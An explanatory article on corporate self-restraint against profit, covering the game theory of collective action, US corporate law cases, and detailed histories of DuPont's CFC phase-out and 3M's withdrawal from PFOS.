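# Historical cases of corporate self-restraint against profit and how they ended

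## What counts as corporate self-restraint, and how it can end

Corporate self-restraint against profit occurs when a company gives up or limits lawful, profitable business because that business does harm. CVS, an American pharmacy chain, stopped selling cigarettes in 2014, although sales were still legal and customers were still buying. Google stopped censoring its search results for users in mainland China in 2010 and gave up most of its place in that market. AI companies have promised limits of their own since 2018. Economists and lawyers have argued over such episodes for decades, partly because competing firms that seek profit have an obvious reason not to behave this way, and partly because some of the best-known examples turn out not to be self-restraint.

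Three kinds of conduct can be mistaken for self-restraint, and the most obvious is obeying a law. Elhauge (2005), in *Sacrificing Corporate Profits in the Public Interest*, uses the hypothetical example of a timber company that could clear-cut its land, felling every tree on it. Clear-cutting is profitable and legal, but most people regard it as irresponsible. Managers who decline to do it are restraining the company, but if a statute banned clear-cutting, they would only be complying with the law.

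Dropping a product that loses money does not count either, but companies' own explanations make it hard to tell this apart from restraint. Managers who give something up often say it will pay in the long run, through goodwill or, in the timber case, through a forest they can harvest later. Elhauge rules out that explanation by supposing that a rival known for clear-cutting bids far more for the company than its shares are worth on the market. The gap between the bid and the market value is then roughly what restraint costs the owners. Real companies seldom have such a clear figure, so outsiders have to estimate the cost from lost sales, closed plants and managers' forecasts at the time.

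Ordinary marketing is harder to separate from self-restraint. Craigslist, the American classified-advertising website, let most people post notices for free and refused to seek more money from its users. In 2010 a judge on the Delaware Court of Chancery, the main American court for disputes between companies and their shareholders, called the free notices a sales tactic, because they drew the crowd that led New York property brokers and employers in some cities to pay to advertise. A company that hopes for some goodwill may still be restraining itself, provided that concern about harm was a real reason for its decision and it expected to end up poorer.

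### Acting alone and acting by code

Restraint is unilateral when a company adopts it without waiting for its rivals to agree or for a law to require it. A voluntary code is a set of rules that an industry or group of companies writes for itself, without the force of law. Industry Canada, then the Canadian government's business department, said a single organisation's written commitments could also be a code. The narrower definition is more useful here because companies that sign a code together are in a different position from a company acting alone. They give up the same thing at the same time, so none of them loses customers to another signatory. They can also write rules that cost them little.

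Several of the famous cases are codes shared by many companies, such as the American cigarette makers' 1964 promise not to aim advertising at the young, the drug makers' limits on gifts to doctors, and the Sullivan Principles, which American companies signed to govern how they treated workers in South Africa under apartheid. Other cases came when a law was already expected. DuPont, the chemical company, announced in 1988 that it would stop making the chlorofluorocarbons that damage the ozone layer, a year after governments had agreed on a treaty to limit them. Such promises can still be worth something, but they are poor evidence of what one company will do by itself while its rivals remain free to carry on.

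### Why rivals matter

Suppose two firms sell the same harmful product and each earns 10 a year. If one stops, it earns 2 from its other business, and the firm still selling gains customers and earns 15. If both stop, each earns 9, because customers spend part of their money on the firms' other goods. The table shows one firm's earnings, first without a fine and then with a fine of 9 on any firm that sells the product.

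| The firm's choice | Earns if its rival sells | Earns if its rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| Sell, no fine | 10 | 15 |
| Sell, fine of 9 | 1 | 6 |
| Stop | 2 | 9 |

Without the fine, a firm does better to sell whatever its rival does: 10 against 2 if the rival sells, and 15 against 9 if the rival stops. With the fine, it does better to stop in both cases, by 2 to 1 and 9 to 6. Any fine above 8 would have this effect. With a fine of 7, each firm's choice would depend on what it expected of the other, since it would do better to stop if its rival stopped (9 against 8) and to sell if its rival sold (3 against 2).

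In the version without a fine, each firm earns slightly more when both sell than when both stop. A problem arises when the people who run the firms mind the harm. If each firm would pay 3 to see the product gone from the market altogether, both stopping is worth 12 to each, against 10 if both sell, so they would rather stop together. Yet each firm still does better to sell, whatever its rival does. Selling is worth 15 against 12 if the rival stops, and 10 against 2 if the rival sells. Both therefore go on selling, which economists call a collective action problem.

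*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, applies the same reasoning to companies that build AI systems. It lists five things that make cooperation more likely, most of which appear in the example: a limited loss for a company whose rivals don't return its restraint (here the loss is 8, which is large), a limited gain from cheating on a rival who has stopped (here 6), a large shared gain if everybody holds back, a large shared loss if nobody does, and trust. The arithmetic suggests some caution about trust, because with the harm valued at 3, two firms that trusted each other completely would still both sell. Trust starts to matter only when each firm values the end of the harm at more than 6, or when the gain from cheating shrinks.

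The example also explains why a company that dislikes its own product might ask for a law against it. The company gets 2 if it stops alone and 9 if a law makes its rival stop too. Askell and colleagues cite Microsoft, which called for regulation that would require companies to invest in safeguards against the misuse of facial recognition.

When buyers can see that a product is dangerous and prefer a safer one, a careless firm loses sales, which can discourage carelessness as a fine would. Askell and colleagues point out that this deterrent fails when buyers cannot judge the danger, or when the harm falls on someone who never bought the product, such as a pedestrian hit by a car with faulty brakes. Many of the harms for which companies have been asked to give up profit are of that sort.

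In practice, stopping alone can cost a company much less than the table shows. If the harmful product brings in a small part of its revenue, the company may earn nearly as much as before and can ignore what its rivals do. But if the product is most of its business, stopping alone may bankrupt it.

The good that restraint does also depends on how rivals respond. Leakage is the share of the forgone sales or activity that rivals take up, so that the harm continues elsewhere. If a firm gives up 100 units and its rivals supply 80 of them, leakage is 80%, and harm falls by only 20 units' worth if the rivals' product is equally harmful. If each of their units did 50% more harm, the 80 replacements would do as much damage as 120 of the originals, and total harm would rise. Leakage is therefore the best argument a reluctant company has ("if we stop, someone else will sell it"), but the argument's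 strength depends on how high leakage is. That is often hard to measure, because sales might have fallen or risen anyway.

### What American corporate law allows

Many people believe that the law requires directors to make as much money as possible for shareholders, and so prevents them from giving up profit for the public good. This idea is called shareholder primacy, and the case usually cited for it is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.*, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 1919.

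In 1916 the Ford Motor Company had a surplus of almost $112 million, but Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends. He planned to build more plants and cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, which the court estimated would reduce the year's income by at least $48 million. He said he wanted to spread the benefits of the industrial system to as many people as possible. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the company, sued. The court said that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders" and upheld an order to pay a large dividend. But it refused to stop the expansion and left prices to the directors, remarking that "judges are not business experts", so Ford kept the policy that was costing shareholders money.

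Scholars still disagree about the case. Rhee (2023) calls the famous sentence about stockholders a gratuitous remark. Elhauge thinks the dividend order had little to do with philanthropy. In his view, Ford was probably withholding dividends so that the minority shareholders would sell to him cheaply, as they eventually did, and a controlling shareholder may not enrich himself that way. Elhauge also stresses the word "primarily", which he thinks leaves room for other aims. His reading is more lenient than the opinion's wording, since the judges also denied that directors may reduce profits to devote them to other purposes. But it fits the result better than it fits the wording.

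Directors' main protection is the business judgment rule, under which a court will not second-guess a decision that could conceivably benefit the company unless the directors had a personal financial stake in it or acted fraudulently or illegally. *Shlensky v. Wrigley*, a 1968 Illinois case that Elhauge describes at length, shows how little the rule requires of them. Philip Wrigley, who controlled the Chicago Cubs baseball team, refused to install stadium lights for night games. According to the shareholder who sued, every other team had installed them to increase revenue, and Wrigley had admitted that he did not care whether the Cubs would gain, because he thought night baseball would damage the neighbourhood. This was self-restraint in the strict sense. The court dismissed the suit because a declining neighbourhood might hurt attendance or property values in the long run, and it did not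 ask whether Wrigley had ever considered that.

Donohue's *Comment on Elhauge* concludes that a well-advised manager can protect almost any decision by invoking the right words. Some laws go further and openly permit managers to sacrifice profit. When Elhauge wrote, every American state let companies make charitable gifts, thirty had statutes allowing managers to weigh the interests of groups such as employees and communities, and no state had a statute imposing a duty to maximise profit. Roe's *Comment on Elhauge* describes these as two ways to reach the same result, one indirect and one explicit.

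Delaware, where many of the largest companies are incorporated, was not among the thirty, and the craigslist case shows the limit there. EBay bought 28.4% of craigslist in 2004 and later started a competing service. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster, who held the rest, responded in 2008 by staggering the elections to the board, issuing new shares in a way that cut eBay's stake to 24.9%, and adopting a rights plan, or "poison pill", that kept eBay from selling its whole holding to one buyer. The court let the staggered board stand and cancelled the other two measures, according to the law firm Potter Anderson's summary, *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* (2010).

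Newmark and Buckmaster had defended the pill as a way to preserve craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths. The judge found that they had adopted it to punish eBay, and added that directors of a for-profit company cannot use a pill to defend a strategy that openly rejects making money for stockholders. "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that", he wrote. The court did not order craigslist to charge more, though the sentence is often quoted as if it had. The two men could go on running the site as they liked while they held the majority. The judge also wrote that under the business judgment rule the court will not question a rational judgment that higher wages, charitable gifts or a particular corporate culture serve stockholders in the end. The pill failed because Delaware courts review takeover defences under a stricter standard, and because the two men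 had openly admitted that profit was not their aim.

Leo Strine took a more skeptical view of this latitude in an essay based on a 2011 lecture, published when he headed the same Delaware court. He argued that society endangers the public interest when it is not realistic about the role of the for-profit corporation. Elhauge defends discretion because no legislature can write rules that catch every harmful act without also catching harmless ones. He argues that conscience and public opinion must therefore cover the rest, and that managers feel both more strongly than scattered shareholders do. The two positions are partly compatible, since managers may be free to act well and still be unlikely to do so.

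For most companies, the pressure against restraint comes more from markets than from courts. Customers go to a rival, the share price falls, and a bidder who would drop the restraint can offer shareholders more than the company is worth with it. Delaware law requires directors to seek the best price only when control of the company is up for sale. Directors who are free to give up profit for the public good have no duty to do so, and corporate law generally gives outsiders no way to hold them to it if they change their minds.

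### Five questions and four outcomes

Five questions help explain what happened in any particular case. The first is what the company promised. Some promises are conditional pledges, which take effect only if a stated event occurs, such as proof of harm, so it matters who decides whether it has occurred. The second is what the promise cost. A sacrifice that an insincere company would find too expensive to copy gives the public evidence of sincerity that a press release cannot. The third is whether rivals followed, did nothing, or took the company's customers. The fourth is what law followed and whether it bound those rivals. Companies sometimes adopt a code to prevent or weaken a law, so the absence of a law may itself be a result of the promise. The fifth is how things stand today.

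The answer to the last question falls under one of four headings. A restraint "held alone" if the company kept to it while rivals remained free to carry on. It "collapsed" if the company dropped it, weakened it until little was left, or broke it in practice. It "held once law bound rivals" if it lasted because a law or treaty put the same limit on competitors, with penalties. It is "still running" if the company keeps to it but has faced too little time or temptation to test it. These headings describe only what happened to the promise. The harm has to be measured separately, because a company can keep its word for decades while its rivals supply nearly everything it gave up.

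## DuPont and the chemicals that thin the ozone layer, 1975–1996

In 1975 DuPont promised to stop making chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, if evidence showed that they endangered health. Its American production for ordinary uses ended about twenty years later. General Motors researchers developed these compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine in the 1920s, and DuPont sold them as Freon. CFCs were cheap, did not burn and were not poisonous in ordinary use. Manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators and car air conditioners, propel deodorant and hairspray from cans, make plastic foam and clean electronic circuits. In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997).

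CFCs were safe to use in a kitchen because they are stable, but that stability also makes them harmful. Almost nothing in the lower air breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light knocks chlorine atoms off them. A chlorine atom takes one of the three oxygen atoms in an ozone molecule, forming chlorine monoxide and leaving ordinary oxygen behind. When the chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms join, which frees the chlorine to destroy more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules this way. Ozone absorbs the ultraviolet rays that cause skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage, so losing ozone increases all three.

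Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California at Irvine, published this theory in 1974. They warned that a 10% loss of ozone could cause as many as 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States alone (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, 2018).

### The 1975 pledge and who was to judge it

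In 1972, before Molina and Rowland published their theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer, DuPont invited the world's CFC makers to discuss where the chemicals went after escaping into the air. Nineteen companies then set up a panel that eventually paid for at least $20 million of research. DuPont became more dismissive once the theory appeared. Raymond McCarthy, a DuPont vice president, told Congress in 1974 that the theory was "purely speculative", according to Multinational Monitor (1990), a magazine critical of large corporations.

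On 30 June 1975 DuPont said in a *New York Times* advertisement that if "reputable evidence" showed that some of these chemicals caused a health hazard by depleting ozone, "we are prepared to stop production of the offending compounds." DuPont did not define reputable evidence, say how much harm would be enough, name anyone to decide, or set a time for stopping, so in practice the decision was its own. Greenpeace (1997), an environmental group that campaigned against the company, cites a trade magazine of 16 July 1975 in which DuPont's chairman called the theory of ozone depletion "a load of rubbish". That fits poorly with Maxwell and Briscoe's portrait of the chairman, Irving Shapiro, as a lawyer who thought public resistance to environmental law was counterproductive. If the quotation is accurate, the head of the company that would judge the evidence had dismissed the theory about two weeks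 after the pledge.

When it made the pledge, DuPont was also urging Congress and regulators to put off any action for two or three years while scientists resolved the uncertainties, and it warned that CFCs supported 200,000 American jobs. Its promise to act if there was proof made that delay easier to defend.

The National Academy of Sciences, which advises the American government, upheld Molina and Rowland's conclusions in 1976, according to the White House's *Stratospheric Ozone*. DuPont carried on, and Greenpeace reports that in 1979 the company was still saying nobody had ever detected any ozone depletion. This suggests that DuPont would accept only a measured loss, not a predicted one.

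DuPont later argued that there was time to find out without harming anyone, because depletion would be gradual and researchers expected answers fairly soon. That argument would be fair if the harm stopped when its cause stopped, but nearly all the CFCs that companies had released by the early 1970s were still in the atmosphere. By the time instruments could detect a loss of ozone, the chlorine that would cause further losses would already be on its way up.

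### SC Johnson leaves, and regulators ban the spray can

SC Johnson, the family-owned American maker of household goods such as Pledge polish and Raid insect spray, announced in June 1975 that it would remove CFCs from all its aerosol products worldwide, without waiting for proof that the chemicals thinned the ozone layer. *Advertising Age* covered the decision on 23 June, a week before DuPont's advertisement appeared.

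SC Johnson's own anniversary press release (2017) says that the company left the aerosol business in several countries where it had no alternative propellant, and gave up its British antiperspirant business, which led the market. The release gives no figure for these losses. Executives at other companies accused Sam Johnson, its chief executive, of recklessness, and one told him to wait for a longer study. In the United States the sacrifice was probably small. Andersen and colleagues report that alternatives for cosmetic and convenience sprays cost much less than CFCs, and SC Johnson advertised the change with a label telling customers to "use with confidence". But advertising does not easily explain why the company would leave a market it led.

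SC Johnson's American rivals followed. Gillette and others brought out ozone-safe sprays and advertised against CFCs, and almost every American company had switched before three federal agencies banned non-essential aerosol uses in 1978. Askell and colleagues argue that lost sales do not discourage careless firms when the harm falls on strangers. By that reasoning, these companies would not have switched, since nobody protects themselves by changing deodorant. They seem to have done so because the press and campaigners had made spray cans notorious and a substitute that worked just as well was already available.

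Outside the United States, SC Johnson appears to have maintained its restraint alone. Canada, the Netherlands and Sweden also passed bans, but the rest of Europe kept using CFCs in aerosols for about another decade. Rivals there could take the customers SC Johnson gave up, though nobody seems to have measured how many they took.

The episode hurt DuPont. As much as a quarter of its CFC business was at risk, and the industry was left with more factories than it needed, which kept CFC prices flat in real terms for more than ten years. American makers lost an estimated 20% of the world market, while ICI in Britain and Atochem in France kept selling to aerosol companies. DuPont concluded that a law binding only American producers would shift business to foreign ones, and from then on it argued that any further limits should be international.

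### The lost years, 1980–1985

In 1980, after the National Academy had predicted an eventual ozone loss of 16%, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending controls beyond aerosols and ultimately banning CFCs. DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and industrial users, to oppose the proposal. The threat of regulation soon faded, as the Reagan administration disliked the proposal and in 1982 and 1983 the National Academy cut its estimate of the eventual loss to between 2% and 4%.

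DuPont spent some $70 million on research into substitutes in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner (2005) in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. By the end of that decade its scientists had found several candidates, though Maxwell and Briscoe say all of them were too toxic or too expensive. DuPont then stopped funding the research. Richard Heckert, who became chairman later in the 1980s, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete" because they cost more. Buyers would not pay several times the price for a coolant while the old one was legal.

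That is true but incomplete. DuPont faced a collective action problem, because a producer that offered only the more expensive chemical would have lost its customers to one that still sold CFCs. But DuPont was also working to prevent the law that would have solved this problem. And by ending the research, it made its 1975 pledge harder to keep, because no substitute would be ready if CFCs were proved harmful.

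### Support for a treaty, 1986–1987

British scientists reported in May 1985 that ozone over Antarctica had been falling sharply every spring. Nobody had predicted a loss so large or so fast, and scientists disagreed about whether chlorine or some natural process caused it. World production of CFCs was growing again, as sales for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam more than made up for the lost aerosol sales.

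In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joseph Steed and Mack McFarland, ran the atmospheric models with that growth included. Almost every scenario showed a significant loss of ozone, and they recommended holding production at its existing level. Steed and the director of the Alliance also thought strict American regulation was coming unless industry acted first, because EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate cut of 85% would stop chlorine from building up.

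The Alliance announced its support for international limits in September 1986, and DuPont followed. Falkner writes that DuPont single-handedly broke the industry's united front. In Maxwell and Briscoe's account, DuPont moved more carefully, first persuading the industrial users, then waiting for the Alliance to take a public position, and then trying to win over the other chemical companies. European producers suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough in substitutes.

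In a statement that month under the name of Joseph Glas, the head of its Freon division, DuPont conceded less than the reaction suggested. Glas saw no immediate hazard at current emissions, but thought it "prudent to limit worldwide emissions" because scientists could not determine what rate of growth was safe. He also wrote that substitutes could be on sale in volume in about five years with "the necessary incentives", which neither the market nor regulation had provided.

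Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on substances that deplete the ozone layer, on 16 September 1987. It required them to halve CFC production and consumption by 1998, according to EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993), and it restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, so that producers could not avoid the limits by moving there. DuPont had wanted a transition of twenty or thirty years, while the EPA and environmental groups were pressing for ten. It accepted the treaty partly because it feared an American law that would require a faster transition, and its support depended on assurances from American officials that the terms would not favor European producers.

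### Twenty days in March 1988

On 22 February 1988 three senators, Robert Stafford, Max Baucus and Dave Durenberger, wrote to DuPont and asked it to honour its pledge from the 1970s. Heckert replied on 4 March that DuPont stood by the commitment, but that the evidence did not point to a need for "dramatic CFC emission reductions". Greenpeace's paper *Du Pont* quotes another sentence of the letter, in which he said there was "no available measure of the contribution of CFCs to any observed ozone change".

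Eleven days later the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists assembled by NASA, published its findings. Ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter, more than the models had predicted. McFarland had been the panel's only member from industry. Maxwell and Briscoe do not say whether he had warned Heckert about the findings.

McFarland and Steed recommended ending production as soon as the findings were public, and senior managers agreed within days. On 24 March DuPont announced that its goal was "an orderly transition to the total phase-out" of the most damaging CFCs. Its analysts now believed that the rate of ozone destruction would more than double over the next century even under the treaty. The announcement set no date, as the Los Angeles Times noted in the headline of *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. DuPont officials said only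 that they hoped to have refrigeration substitutes within five years, repeating what Glas had said eighteen months earlier.

Lee Thomas, who ran the EPA, welcomed DuPont's announcement as "an unmistakable signal" that alternatives could be ready soon. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, said that a late conversion was better than none. An ICI executive was less impressed, remarking that everyone had known for some time that the old CFCs would eventually go.

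### What DuPont was giving up

DuPont was selling CFCs worth $600 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. That was about a quarter of the world's supply but about 2% of the company's sales. Margins were also low, with after-tax operating profit at about 1.6% of CFC sales in the late 1970s and about 3% in the early 1980s. If a 3% margin still applied in 1988, the business earned around $18 million a year. DuPont wrote in its 1992 environmental report that stopping would have "no meaningful impact on our financial results".

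DuPont had more at stake in what would replace CFCs. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that the world market was worth $2.7 billion a year, and a ban would reopen it to competition. DuPont's best hope was 134a, a compound that contains no chlorine and could replace CFCs in refrigerators and car air conditioners. It still had to pass years of safety tests, which a promising solvent had just failed because it poisoned laboratory animals. Allied-Signal, the second-largest American producer, was testing its own alternatives, as were companies in Japan and elsewhere. If 134a failed, DuPont could lose a market that it dominated.

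After the treaty, DuPont had the largest substitutes programme in the industry, committing over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, by Falkner's figures. In September 1988 it said it would start making 134a commercially in Texas in 1990. By the beginning of 1994 it had spent over $500 million on alternatives.

### From a goal to a deadline

DuPont and the governments pushed the end date forward by turns.

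| Announced | By | End date for CFC production |
|---|---|---|
| September 1987 | Montreal Protocol | None (half by 1998) |
| March 1988 | DuPont | None (a goal of stopping) |
| Later in 1988 | DuPont | Turn of the century |
| June 1990 | Treaty revision, London | 2000 |
| 1990 | US Clean Air Act Amendments | 2000 |
| October 1991 | DuPont | 1996 |
| Early 1992 | President George Bush | End of 1995 |
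| November 1992 | Treaty revision, Copenhagen | 1 January 1996 |
| March 1993 | DuPont | End of 1994 |
| January 1994 | DuPont, at the EPA's request | End of 1995 |

In 1988, 1991 and 1993, DuPont announced dates or goals that went beyond what the law required. Each was some years off, and twice a treaty or statute caught up before DuPont had lost any sales by keeping its promise. But in January 1990 it testified that a deadline of July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to a congressional report quoted by the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy site that collects industry warnings about regulation. In October 1991, after the United Nations Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization had found that ozone was thinning faster than expected, DuPont adopted 1996 as its own deadline. Its Texas plant was due to open between the testimony and this announcement.

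The last reversal came from the government. In its 1993 rule, the EPA allowed producers to make CFCs in 1995 at 25% of their 1986 level. DuPont held about half of the allowances, so its plan to stop a year early threatened a shortage. Industry groups warned of hardship for owners of equipment that used CFCs. Two environmental groups wanted all production to stop by January 1995, and one commenter cited the plans of DuPont and the European Community as proof that this was possible. DuPont told the agency that it expected little demand in 1995 but would not object if the agency acted to make the full amount available. The EPA sided with the equipment owners. Older car air conditioners had no drop-in replacement for the CFC they used, and the agency had turned down several exemption requests on the assumption that producers would make the full 1995 allowance.

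The EPA asked DuPont to keep producing CFCs for a year longer than it had planned. Roberts (1994) reported in the trade paper *Supermarket News* that DuPont could make up to 84 million pounds of CFCs in 1995 but said it would make only enough to fill orders. Environmental groups criticised the company for the extension. This criticism seems unfair, because DuPont had more to gain from an early end to production, when customers who could not buy CFCs would have had to look at the alternatives in which it had invested heavily.

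American CFC production stopped at the start of 1996, except for uses that the EPA (1995) exempted. By then the treaty bound DuPont's rivals in other rich countries to the same date, so DuPont's phase-out belongs under "held once law bound rivals". The treaty let developing countries use CFCs until 2010, and DuPont had limited its promise accordingly, saying in an April 1992 advertisement that it would stop selling CFCs as soon as possible in the United States "and other developed countries".

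### Why DuPont changed its mind

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont was pursuing a regulatory strategy. CFCs had become a low-margin commodity after the aerosol ban. The substitutes would be speciality chemicals that were difficult to make and had few competitors, and DuPont expected them to sell for five to ten times the price. At five times the price, a company that kept only 30% of its old volume would take in 50% more revenue. Nobody would pay that price while CFCs were on sale, so the market for substitutes depended on governments. A worldwide limit on CFCs would create that market and also bind European producers. In their reading, DuPont made its real decision in 1986, and the 1988 announcement only sped up the change. They add that one vice president urged his colleagues to move before another producer did, so that DuPont would get the credit.

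The dates support much of this theory. DuPont let its substitute research lapse when regulation became unlikely, revived it in 1986 when regulation looked likely, and raised spending sharply once the treaty was signed. It opposed a 1996 deadline before its new plant was due to open and adopted one afterwards. Other dates fit the theory less well. CFC profits had been poor since the late 1970s, and for most of a decade DuPont responded by cutting costs and fighting regulation. Low profits made it willing to leave CFCs, but they were not enough to make it do so. A company set on a ban also would not have asked for twenty or thirty years to carry it out, or told three senators as late as March 1988 that deep cuts were unnecessary.

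Some writers cite expiring patents as a motive, but the patents on the original CFCs had run out decades earlier, and DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents played no part. Andersen and colleagues also record a claim by sceptics that the producers had invented the ozone problem to sell new chemicals. The fact that DuPont spent twelve years disputing the ozone theory counts against this claim.

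DuPont said it followed the science. Heckert said that when hard evidence appeared "we didn't hesitate to act", and another DuPont official told Congress that nobody discussed money in the week of the decision. This explanation is convincing for March 1988. DuPont refused on the 4th, the panel reported on the 15th, and DuPont reversed itself on the 24th, while nothing about the market for substitutes changed. The explanation is weaker for other periods. Neither the National Academy's 1976 report nor the Academy's prediction of a 16% loss changed the company's position. In the autumn of 1987 research aircraft found chlorine monoxide in the Antarctic ozone hole, strong evidence that chlorine was doing the damage, yet five months later Heckert still wrote that no measure of CFCs' contribution existed. In his defence, one could say that the pledge was about health and few people live under the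 Antarctic hole, whereas the panel found losses over the United States and Europe. The 1986 shift also had some scientific basis, in Steed and McFarland's models, but DuPont said at the time that measurements showed no lasting change in global ozone, so the evidence did not meet the standard of proof it had applied since 1975.

The threat of American law fits 1986 better, because Steed expected strict domestic rules if industry did nothing. The EPA had also threatened a ban in 1980, but DuPont fought it and won because the new administration did not want one. In 1986 the ozone hole was front-page news and the head of the EPA was calling for action. By March 1988 Congress was considering bills that went beyond the treaty, and the senators' letter had publicly embarrassed DuPont. The company denied that the letter had affected its decision, but when its officials toured the Senate to explain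 the new policy, they left out Stafford, who had instigated the letter.

Fear of lawsuits is the explanation with the least support. A company that kept selling a product after admitting that it caused cancer might well have worried about liability, but Maxwell and Briscoe, who had help from DuPont officials, don't mention lawsuits over CFCs. A patient would also have struggled to trace a tumour to one company's CFCs.

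The most likely explanation combines these accounts. The ozone hole made regulation probable, and by 1987 DuPont had worked out that a worldwide limit would hurt it less than an American one and might even be profitable. When the panel's findings arrived, admitting that the condition in the 1975 pledge had been met therefore did the company little harm. The strategy may have earned DuPont less than it had hoped. In 1990 Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and set limits on several of the transitional substitutes. The electronics industry, DuPont's most profitable remaining CFC customer, switched to cleaning circuit boards with water or to processes that needed no cleaning. Andersen and colleagues estimate that by 2017 only about 15% of the uses that had once needed ozone-depleting chemicals had moved to the kind of fluorinated substitute that DuPont was selling.

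## 3M leaves PFOS and DuPont moves into PFOA

In May 2000, 3M, the American maker of Post-it notes and Scotch tape, announced that it would stop making PFOS, a chemical used in its Scotchgard stain repellent, and a closely related chemical called PFOA. No law or treaty required 3M to stop, whereas DuPont had stopped making CFCs under a treaty that also bound its rivals. No rival joined 3M, and DuPont, which had been buying PFOA from 3M, started making its own.

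PFOS and PFOA belong to a family of synthetic chemicals called PFAS. Each has a chain of eight carbon atoms, nearly all of them bonded to fluorine. The chain repels both water and oil, and the bonds are so strong that the chemicals hardly break down in nature. According to ITRC's *PFAS Reductions and Alternative PFAS Formulations*, a guide for American environmental regulators, about 41% of 3M's output of PFOS and related compounds went into grease-resistant packaging, about 36% into treatments for carpets, clothing and leather, and about 3% into firefighting foam. Manufacturers used PFOA mostly as a processing aid in making Teflon and similar plastics.

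PFOS attaches to proteins in the blood and liver, rather than collecting in fat as many pollutants do, and the kidneys remove it very slowly. In 2000 the EPA estimated that the human body takes four years to get rid of half of the PFOS it holds. At that rate, someone who takes in the same small amount every day eventually carries about 2,100 days' worth.

### What 3M announced and what it cost

In its press release of 16 May, 3M (2000) attributed the decision to its "principles of responsible environmental management" and said its products were safe. The affected lines brought in about 2% of its nearly $16 billion in annual sales, or roughly $320 million. 3M expected to take a one-time charge of about $200 million and still meet analysts' forecasts for the year. About 1,500 of its 71,000 employees had jobs connected with the products.

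As with DuPont's CFCs, the business was too small for 3M's survival to depend on it. edie's *Phase-out of POP-like chemical turns spotlight on fluorocarbons* reported that 3M's shares rose $4.125 that day, though they lost most of the gain within two days. 3M also kept some of the business, reformulating Scotchgard and continuing to make PFAS with shorter carbon chains, which leave the body faster but are also very persistent.

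3M had promised to "substantially" end production by the end of 2000, and its *Phase Out Timeline* (2001), an internal draft, records that most of it had stopped by then. The exceptions included PFOS-related chemicals for aircraft hydraulics and PFOA for customers who had no substitute, both of which 3M planned to supply until the end of 2002. ITRC dates the end of the phase-out to 2008.

### How voluntary it was

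Two days after the announcement, EPA officials told the *New York Times* that they had pressed 3M to act and would have moved to take the product off the market if the company had refused. 3M replied that it had negotiated with the agency but made the decision itself. Sloan (2000), in *The New York Times Article Today about the EPA's Version of Why*, forwarded the story to colleagues at 3M and calculated that, at 97 kilograms, he would have to eat a third of a gram of PFOS a day to match the dose that killed most of the offspring in a rat study. His arithmetic was right, but the same study found harm at an eighth of that dose, and people retain PFOS for years.

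EPA officials were less sure of their powers in private. On the day of the announcement, Auer, who ran the agency's chemical control division, told foreign regulators in an email that 3M had acted "following negotiations with EPA" (Auer 2000, *Phaseout of PFOS*). He considered continued production unacceptable because of the possible long-term harm, but conceded that regulation would have been "difficult and time consuming at best".

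Higgins (2003), in *3M and the Withdrawal of PFOS*, concludes that the threat of a ban on PFOS was practically nonexistent. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 was much more lenient towards chemicals already on the market than towards new ones. To ban an existing chemical, the EPA had to show that the chemical posed an unreasonable risk, and to weigh its benefits, the substitutes and the economic cost. The agency tried to ban nearly all uses of asbestos in 1989, after almost ten years of work and a 45,000-page record, but a federal appeals court struck down the rule. The evidence against PFOS was far weaker, since nobody had shown that it harmed people at ordinary levels of exposure.

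The EPA could still hurt 3M without banning anything. Higgins points out that officials were already describing PFOS as persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic, almost the same words the government had used for DDT and PCBs. Customers who learned that such a chemical was in their carpets and popcorn bags might have stopped buying those products. 3M would then have faced a long public fight over a business that made up 2% of its sales.

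3M also risked lawsuits. Someone who sues over a defective product only has to show that it more likely than not caused the injury, a lower standard than the one the EPA had to meet. Higgins thought such a claim would fail at the exposures of the time but could succeed later if PFOS kept accumulating. But he thought liability played only a minor part in 3M's decision, and concluded that the company mainly wanted to do "the right thing". His best evidence was that 3M had told the EPA about PFOS in the general population's blood long before the law required it to.

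That evidence looks weaker beside what 3M had known. Mother Jones' *Coming Clean*, based on internal company documents, describes 3M-sponsored studies from the late 1970s in which every monkey exposed to PFOS died. In 1981 the company moved 13 women of childbearing age out of its plant in Decatur, Alabama, after finding PFOS in their blood, and let them return once it had decided there was no risk of birth defects. San Diego Earth Times' *The Scotchgard Papers* reports that in 1997 3M found PFOS in blood-bank samples it had meant to use as clean comparisons for its workers' blood.

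Rich Purdy, an ecotoxicologist at 3M, then calculated that seals and killer whales could be taking in more than the amounts known to affect animals. In Minnesota Public Radio's *Part 4*, he says he wanted to report this to the EPA but his managers were not ready to. He also says they discouraged staff from writing down their concerns and had them stamp documents "attorney-client privilege", because they expected lawsuits. Larry Zobel, 3M's medical director, remembered the stamp, but said the company was waiting for validated data and always expected everything to become public. The EPA later took action against 3M for failures to report information on chemical risks, several of which concerned PFOS and PFOA, according to an agency release reposted by Nexreg.

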